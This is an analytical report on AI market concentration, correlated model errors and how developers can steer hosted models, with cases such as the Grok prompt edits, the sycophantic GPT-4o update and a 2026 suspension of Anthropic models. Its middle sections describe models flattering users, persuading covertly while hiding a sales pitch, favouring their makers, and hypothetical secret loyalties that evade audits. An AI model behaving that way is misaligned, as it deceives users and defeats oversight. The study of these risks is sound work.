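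Large companies spread their purchases even more widely. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of them were testing or using three or more families of models. But a company with three suppliers may use each for a different job. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic in software development and data analysis.

Overall market shares can hide concentration in a particular task. Suppose hospitals spend equal amounts on summarising notes and on sorting referrals. One developer has 90% of the market for summarising notes and 10% of the market for sorting referrals, and its only rival has the reverse. Each has half of the total, so the combined HHI is 5,000, but the HHI within each task is 8,200. For a patient waiting for a referral, the concentration in referral sorting matters more than the combined figure.

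Spending shares also give more weight to expensive uses and models. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $77.3 billion on AI applications, including $34.0 billion on coding tools. Open-weight models have 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. How much a developer could steer depends on the share of referrals, loans or benefit claims its models handle, and none of these sources measures that.

### The network behind the products

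A hospital can rely on fewer AI developers than the number of companies it buys from. In Cen and colleagues' supply-chain data, IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when a client's application needs them. If a hospital buys one product from IBM and another from OpenAI, both might therefore run on the same model.

Cen and colleagues also used their data to measure concentration across the industry. They removed organisations that rarely appeared, which left 4,520. They then kept only established ties between companies, which left 3,677 companies. The top 10% of these had 80% of the ties. The HHI was 200 on the scale used above (0.020 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1). For ties that involved AI models it was 360, the same as if about 28 companies had equal shares.

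That is far from Menlo's 2.4 because Cen and colleagues count relationships, not revenue. A supply link between two companies counts once a month, whether it is a small trial or a billion-dollar contract. The network also includes customers and investors, so the shares are not suppliers' market shares. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. But they also searched for 36 model providers by name, which makes the network look more concentrated, because that search would have found many ties to those companies in any case.

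Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures are mixed. Between December 2022 and June 2026, the share of ties held by the top 10% of companies and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, both rose overall. But the number of equal-sized companies implied by the HHI also rose, which indicates less concentration. This can happen when hundreds of small companies join, because the top 10% then includes more companies and its combined share can grow even while the shares of the largest few fall. Menlo's figures give clearer evidence of a rise, though only over one year.

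Some of the leading suppliers also have stakes in one another. In the data, Google and Anthropic have ties in 44 of the 48 months studied, with an investment tie in 40 and a supply tie in 34. An investor does not necessarily control a company, and these two compete for customers. But if Google could direct Anthropic, it would make sense to add their market shares together, which would raise Menlo's HHI by 2 × 55 × 9 = 990 points.

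### Why so few developers lead

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) examines how the cost of training models shapes the market. It identifies computing power, data and skilled staff as the key inputs, and finds large economies of scale and scope.

Economies of scale arise because a developer pays to train a model only once, however many customers use it. In a hypothetical case where training costs $2 billion, a developer with a million customers has to recover $2,000 from each, while a rival with 100,000 has to recover $20,000. Economies of scope arise because the same model can write software, summarise medical notes and answer customers, so a developer that trains it for one market can enter the others cheaply.

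Korinek and Vipra also discuss two ways the market could become more concentrated. It could tip, which happens when a company's lead helps it get further ahead, for instance by bringing in money to train a better model. Developers could also integrate vertically by moving into their suppliers' or customers' businesses. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of the research, says developers will have growing incentives to combine with chip makers and providers of consumer products. Something like this has already happened in programming, where developers sell their own coding agents. Menlo estimates that revenue from these agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew to $10 billion.

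Today's leading developers may not keep their lead. Korinek and Vipra describe competition among them as fierce. *Neural Network Effects*, which they wrote for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 competing companies in October 2024. Since then, Google's share of spending on hosted models has more than halved in a single year, by Menlo's estimate, and the share of businesses in the Ramp data that are SpaceXAI customers rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month. The market seems to have room for only a few large suppliers at a time, but which companies they are can change quickly. A developer that expects to lose its position has less time to use it to gain power, but may be more tempted to try.

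### When firms share one model

*Monoculture*, a term from farming, here means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is a shock, as when one disease destroys every field of the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions without any shock, even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

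In one model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use a ranking by its own staff, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a ranking by an algorithm, which has fewer mistakes but is identical for both firms. If the algorithm ranks an excellent candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas if one firm's staff overlook her, the other's may still notice her.

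Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Staff rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. I assume the Mallows model of errors, one of those in the paper, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

 Each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for staff and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

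| | Other firm uses staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their hires average 6.18, compared with 6.21 if both rely on their own staff to choose. The loss is less than 1%, and a better algorithm would remove it. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 64% of the time, hires would average 6.35 when both firms used it.

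Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, for any given level of staff accuracy there is some algorithm that has this harmful effect, but they did not show that a typical algorithm does. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

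The average quality of hires can stay high even if every firm rejects the same people. Suppose five firms each reject 20% of the same 100,000 applicants. If they decide independently, all five reject about 32 people (0.2⁵, or 0.032%). If they all use one model and give it identical inputs, they reject the same 20,000. Real firms would usually fall somewhere between, because they want different skills and write different instructions.

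### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using five developers' models would solve this problem only if the models made different mistakes. Suppose all five reject the same 10% of applicants, and each independently rejects one in nine of the rest. Each firm still rejects 20% of applicants, but every firm now rejects the same 10% or so. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that different models, or copies of one model, make on the same cases.

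In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, called Helm. Good models agree on most questions because they are right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the first leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

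Choosing a different developer had little effect. Having the same developer raised a pair of models' agreement by about 2 percentage points on Helm, after the researchers accounted for accuracy, and by almost 7 on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

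Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

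Both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 newer models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. In a pool of 15 models, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same developer and 0.46 for models from different developers. Removing the answer options from a set of science questions exposed far more shared failure, with all the models wrong on the same 12.7%. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate shared failures in hospitals, where models mostly write free text.

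Perhaps some questions would mislead anyone, people included. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the two by having nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

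The corresponding figure for human judges was 5.8, so people shared far fewer of their errors. But the test defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 people chose, so some of the models' "errors" could be reasonable disagreements with the majority. Kohli's 2.2 votes and Menlo's 2.4 suppliers are similar only by coincidence, since Kohli's figure is based on opinions and Menlo's on money.

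*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests that rival models make similar errors because their developers train on much of the same internet text, use similar human feedback and build on similar designs. The correlations probably overstate how alike the models are, because even independent forecasters are wrong together when something surprising happens.

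Buyers can find models that differ more, but they have to test for the differences. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the patterns in 38 models' answers to everyday prompts and used the results to pick groups of five. When these groups voted, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou argue that the number of providers alone is a poor guide to whether models will fail together.

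Kim and colleagues simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked them at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview. When the firms used various language models, around 20% got none, though some of those may have been poor candidates. In a second simulation, each firm had one post and applicants could choose between offers. When every firm used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured ones had several offers to choose from, but the firms did worse at hiring the best people.

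### When sameness gives a developer power

If five employers use one developer's model, that developer can make a single update that changes which applicants all five reject. If the employers use models from five different developers that share a flaw, just as many people may be rejected by all five, but no developer chose who they would be, and none can change that alone. A developer would need its competitors to cooperate, or would have to corrupt something they all use, such as common training data. Correlated errors therefore make it more likely that many institutions will fail at once, but they do not make any one developer more powerful.

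The exception is a model that one company builds on another's weights. In the Helm data, two of Meta's Llama models, one of them based on the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. If a model's ordinary mistakes carry over to models built on it, a deliberate slant might too. An employer that switched to one of those models would have a new supplier but could still be getting the first developer's slant.

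Similar models can also be poor checks on one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers and found that they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A regulator that used one developer's model to audit another's would probably miss errors that both models made.

Steering is easier for such an audit to catch, because the second developer has not put the same slant into its own model. The models' usual similarity might even help. If the two models had agreed on 95% of referrals for a year, then on only 92% in the week after one of them was updated, the hospital would have good reason to ask what had changed. To notice the drop, it would need to have been running both models on the same patients all along.

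## Changing what an installed model does

A developer can change a model that an organisation already relies on in several ways, the most obvious being an update. For example, a bank's staff might use a hosted model to draft a recommendation to approve or decline each small-business loan application. The developer could shift those recommendations by changing the model's training, its behaviour rules or the hidden instructions that accompany each request, by releasing a new version, or by routing requests to a different model.

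### From training to routing

Changes to the training data alter a model most deeply. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, compare the techniques that developers use to make models safe and helpful, and argue that they can also serve censorship and manipulation. If a developer filters a subject out of a model's initial training text, the model lacks information about it unless later training or the request itself supplies it. This requires training the model from scratch, which is expensive and takes months. Outsiders can also influence the training data. Ball and Hackemann cite research showing that Western models withhold some information from people who write in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. The models' developers may never have intended this.

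After this first stage, developers train the model to answer in particular ways by rewarding some answers and penalising others. A developer chooses the people who rate the answers and tells them what to look for, so it can reward whatever it likes. This costs less than repeating the first stage, and the effects persist, although further training can remove them. Some developers write their rules in ordinary language and train the model to apply them, which makes the rules easier to revise. A bank can read the rules OpenAI publishes, called the Model Spec, but can't tell from them how closely the model follows each one. Governments can also intervene at this stage. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

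Hidden instructions are much quicker to change. The developer edits a few lines of text, and the new wording applies from the next request. The model's knowledge stays the same, so Ball and Hackemann call this kind of control superficial. Filters also act while the model is handling requests. Journalists at the *Financial Times* watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then saw a refusal replace it on the screen.

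A new version can combine all of these changes under an old name. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for political positions. The August 2024 version moved people's opinions by 8.6 percentage points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The two were thought to be the same size but differed in their later training. Developers often let business customers request a dated version, which postpones such a change until the developer retires that version.

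Routing, the choice of which model handles each request, can change the answers a customer gets without altering any model. A company that runs several models can send easy requests to a cheap one and hard requests to an expensive one, usually to save money, and it can change the sorting rule whenever it likes. If the rule began sending a bank's applications from rural towns to a weaker model, the bank might notice only that some recommendations had become vaguer.

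The speeds below are rough.

| Point of control | Who can use it | How fast | What the bank can see | Can the bank's prompt override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer; indirectly, anyone who shapes public text | Months | Almost nothing | Only by supplying missing facts |
| Training objectives and behaviour rules | Developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Weeks or months | The rules, if published | Habits often, firm rules no |
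| Hidden instructions and filters | Developer, including single employees with access | Minutes or hours | Nothing, unless published | Some instructions, but not filters |
| New version | Developer | A day or two | A version name or notice, if there is one | In part, as for training |
| Routing | Whoever runs the service | Minutes | Perhaps the name of the model used | No |

The bank's own instructions protect it best when they are specific. If its prompt lists the lending criteria and tells the model to report on each one separately, the developer has less room to bias the result. A general instruction to be fair protects the bank much less. The bank also can't correct a change it doesn't know about. If the model has stopped mentioning that a firm's largest customer pays late, nobody at the bank will think to instruct the model to mention it.

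### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed a model used by hundreds of millions of people and then had to reverse the change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending the new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April and finished the next day. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. As well as flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

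OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Results from its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

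By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI edited the hidden instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all.

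On this account, nobody at OpenAI intended the model to flatter people. But OpenAI approved the update even though it could inspect the training and test the model before release. A bank using the model would have had less chance of catching the problem in advance, though the public noticed it within a few days of the update's release.

### Who changed Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. It posts answers publicly on Musk's social network X, so thousands of people can see a change in its behaviour within minutes, and they saw several in 2025.

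In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the answers stopped within a few hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a similar case from February. Users asked Grok to show how it had reached an answer and found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who "thought it would help", said Musk had not been involved, and removed the instruction.

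If xAI's explanations are right, individual employees were responsible for these incidents. That would show that one person with access to a text file can have a developer's power over a model, and that a bank using the model has to trust the company's internal controls as well as its intentions. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

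The events of July are harder to classify. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed its policy and updated Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code change late on 7 July also brought withdrawn instructions back into use, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted praise for Hitler and antisemitic remarks, until xAI switched off its public replies.

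xAI presented the July posts as the result of a faulty update. It seems very unlikely that the company wanted them, but somebody there had written the old instructions, and one of them closely resembles the policy that the company had just published. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, also noticed that the line about offending people was missing from the history of prompts that xAI had made public. Two months after the company promised openness, outsiders still could not have found the instruction by reading the published file.

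Musk also changed Grok's answers deliberately. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, WBUR (2025) reported. To measure such changes, the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions using the hidden instructions that xAI had given it on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), so hidden instructions can change a model's answers quickly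 but not precisely.

This is the clearest documented case of steering, since an owner named a direction and many answers moved that way. It differs from the feared case because Musk announced what he was doing, and because xAI sold businesses a separate version of Grok without these instructions. That version's answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, so a bank that had built it into its lending would have avoided the slant. OpenAI's account likewise concerns ChatGPT, and a business that used a dated version of GPT-4o could have stayed on that version. Both companies showed that they could change a hosted model within hours. The same tools would work on a model inside a bank's software, but neither episode shows a developer using them there to shift a customer's decisions.

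### How far a slanted model moves people

A change in the model's answers matters only if people act on them. Early experiments, including one by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, used models that suggest words while people write. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes the results as mixed. In its own experiment, people talked freely with the model.

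Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each person used GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it briefly with the model (five exchanges on average) and then made a final decision. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

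Of the participants who used a slanted model, 54% recognised the slant, but they seemed to be swayed as much as the others. This comparison is weak, because only about 50 people in each party noticed, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. The slanted models used much the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things, such as the sacrifices of veterans or the needs of the vulnerable. A model could slant a loan recommendation in the same way without stating anything false.

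The comparison of GPT-4o versions comes from Hackenburg and Tappin's study, which was far larger. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Opinions moved by 8.3 points when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 when it was to use facts and evidence. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51%. Using personal details about the listener added less than one point. The researchers also estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points.

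The developer has strong tools for making a model more persuasive, but others have them too. One training method made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The techniques that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate, which might help an expert reader catch such models.

Most readers probably would not notice if a model told them something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, mainly because they wrote more. When the AI had to write short messages at human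 speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They suggest that even if every campaign can buy the same model, the companies that supply persuasive models could gain power, because those companies decide which positions the models will argue for.

A shopping experiment comes closer to covert steering, because people made a real choice without knowing that the model had a purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

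| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

When the chatbot hid its sales pitch, the effect above the 20% expected by chance fell by roughly half. The pitch was also harder to detect, with 14.6% of people in that group reporting any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly. Results were similar across the five models, each from a different developer. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it after Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored.

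### From a reader to a bank

None of these people worked in an institution with rules, colleagues and a record of past decisions. A loan officer has written criteria and a manager, and knows lending better than a member of the public knows the Lacey Act (one of Fisher's topics). The officer may also lose a bonus if the loan goes bad, whereas a person choosing a free book risks little by taking the chatbot's advice. These differences suggest that a slanted model would influence the officer less.

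Other differences, however, could give the model more influence. The officer might read 40 recommendations a day and have three minutes for each. It also matters much less that persuasion fades, because the model produces a fresh recommendation for each applicant and the bank has usually acted on it before the effect wears off. If the recommendation goes straight into an automated approval, the model doesn't have to persuade anyone.

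The shopping results also show why depth of use matters. Putting sponsored books first had little effect when people had time to look through the list. The order of a clinic's call list has far more effect, without persuading anyone, because the nurse runs out of time before reaching the bottom.

Fisher and colleagues mention earlier studies in which slanted text from a model influenced medical classifications and hiring in education, though the text was fixed and the tasks were often fictional. These studies make it plausible that slanted models also influence professionals, but they don't establish by how much. The 20-point shift that the covert chatbot produced among book buyers would be a poor estimate of the effect on a bank.

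### Models that favour their makers

A developer might benefit from a slant it did not add. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in word-association tasks, models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. If the bank asked such a model which AI supplier to use next year, it would have reason to discount the answer.

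But word associations are very different from decisions, and the results for more realistic tasks are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to judge a social media post about whether current kinds of AI would reach human-level general intelligence by 2035, and varied which company the post tagged. Two GPT models gave the same probability when the post tagged OpenAI. Google's Gemini was less favourable when it tagged Google. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had models score plans for defending computer networks under swapped names, so that Gemini, for example, scored Claude's plan labelled as "Gemini". On average, seeing its own name on a plan did not change the score a model gave.

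Models may still rate their own text more highly than other text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes this tendency in models that act as judges. One explanation is familiarity, so the preference may be for a style rather than an author. Even so, if the bank's model scored business plans, applicants who had used the same developer's model to write theirs might do slightly better. Other applicants would hear about this, and more of them would buy that developer's product. The developer would gain customers from a bias it had not designed and might not know about.

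### Hidden loyalties

Training can put a slant into a model's weights without leaving readable instructions like those behind Grok's behaviour. An extreme form is a secret loyalty to a person or small group, which the non-profit 80,000 Hours thinks may become possible as AI advances. It expects that outsiders might find such loyalties very hard to detect, especially if one company were so far ahead that nobody else had models good enough to check its work. Models that help to build their successors might also pass the loyalty on.

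How likely this is remains a matter of judgement, and the flattering GPT-4o update can support either side. OpenAI's staff did not foresee what their own changes to the training would produce, which suggests that it would be hard to train in a precise and dependable loyalty that nobody notices. But they also missed in testing a trait that was obvious to the public within days, and a hidden loyalty would by definition be less obvious. Ball and Hackemann's point that further training can remove what later training added is somewhat reassuring, but mainly for those who can retrain the model, and a bank with hosted access generally can't do so fully. The plot would also need any insiders who knew of it to stay silent. 80,000 Hours thinks that audits of models and better internal security are fairly practical ways to stop people from training AI to advance their own interests.

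A developer could make a bank's model favour one industry's loan applications by slightly changing how it weighs ordinary facts, without giving it secret loyalties.

### Detecting a two-point shift

A common reply is that people would notice steering and punish the developer. Past cases support the claim that people would notice. Users caught Grok's February instruction, its answers about South Africa and its praise for Hitler, and they noticed within days that GPT-4o had started flattering them. These were all changes in the wording of answers that many people could read and share. The known cases are also only those that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many went unseen.

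A shift in a rate is harder to see, as with the clinic's two-point fall in referrals. Suppose the bank approves 60% of applications and the developer's change lowers this to 58%. The number of applications that the bank would have to compare, in each of two periods, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the bank an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With the bank's figures:

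n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,480

If the bank handles 50 applications each working day, it needs 190 working days of decisions after the change, or about nine months, to detect it. A bank with long, stable records of its old rate would need about half as many new cases. Twenty banks of this size that pooled their data could detect the change in two weeks. If the approval rate had instead dropped from 60% to 40%, 94 applications from each period would be enough, and the bank would have the new ones in two days. A shift one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many cases to detect.

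A targeted change is even harder to detect. If it affects only restaurants, and restaurants submit 5% of applications, the overall approval rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who suspected that restaurants were the target could look at them separately, but would still need about 9,480 restaurant applications from each period, which would take 15 years at this bank.

The bank can do much better if it keeps a set of old applications and runs them through the model before and after each update. Because the applications are the same both times, a difference in the recommendations can't come from a change in applicants. Suppose an update turns 7% of the recommendations from approve to decline and 5% the other way. The bank would need roughly 2,350 applications to detect the two-point net shift, and the model could process them in an afternoon. To detect the same shift among restaurants,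 the bank would need 2,350 restaurant applications, so it would have to decide in advance to test restaurants.

Even a clear result would not show that anyone had steered the model. The developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that the new version is better at spotting risky loans. The bank can't observe whether the applicants it now declines would have repaid, because it didn't lend to them. If it tracked 100 separate rates at the 5% threshold, it would also expect about five false alarms in a period when nothing had changed, and its staff might soon stop investigating.

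Even when people notice that a developer has slanted its model, customers may not punish it. On 15 July 2025, a week after Grok's posts about Hitler, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder. In October 2026, the share of businesses in Ramp's payment data that bought from Musk's AI business rose by half in a month. Open steering of the public chatbot had not kept those customers away, though they may have wanted the model for programming and never seen the slant.

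## Cutting off access and seeing how customers use the model

Cutting off access to a model doesn't depend on secrecy, so its main limit is how much each side would lose. A bank's staff would notice the cutoff at their next request, whereas they could need nine months to discover that the developer had altered the model.

### Blocking and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the best-known account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can deny others access to it, which they called the chokepoint effect. The state can also observe what passes through the hub, which they called the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

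One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. A state can do this only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and laws that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had used the internet mainly to watch others, partly because it had no comparable legal means of cutting them off.

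A single AI developer is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, and a rival network without members would be useless. But a clinic's summaries are just as good if no other clinic uses the same model, so a clinic cut off by one developer can switch to another if it bears the cost of moving. A government may have a stronger chokepoint than any developer. The three developers that take at least 88% of business spending on hosted models are all American, so the US government could order all three to cut off the same customers. Those customers would be left with open-weight models and a few foreign suppliers.

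The panopticon effect, in which whoever runs a network's hub can observe what passes through it, applies more directly to AI models than to payment networks. A payment message contains little more than names, account numbers and an amount, while a clinic's request for a summary contains the patient's notes. Encryption protects those notes on the way to the data centre, but the machines there normally have to decrypt them before the model can summarise them.

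### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using either version. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone but kept its older models available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according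 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The government cited national security but published neither the order nor its reasoning. The concern began at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that a researcher there had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

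Anthropic argued that this was no reason to recall a model. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day. The company later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. It also said that no developer can make a model impossible to misuse, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most of what outsiders know about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making it look minor.

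City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that the government originally wanted to go further than a ban on foreigners and make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them. The administration was already in a separate dispute with the company over military use of its models, which led some observers to suspect that it had singled Anthropic out.

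The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the Commerce Department notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting, because the model's weights never left the country. Reddie points out that only access crossed the border, and that if letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export, the export can happen while the foreigner and the model are both in California.

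On 26 June, the department let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The government obtained changes to both the model's behaviour and its developer's conduct by withholding the model from the public. Before the service returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and report serious misuse promptly, though it had already been doing some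 of this.

### What the suspension cost

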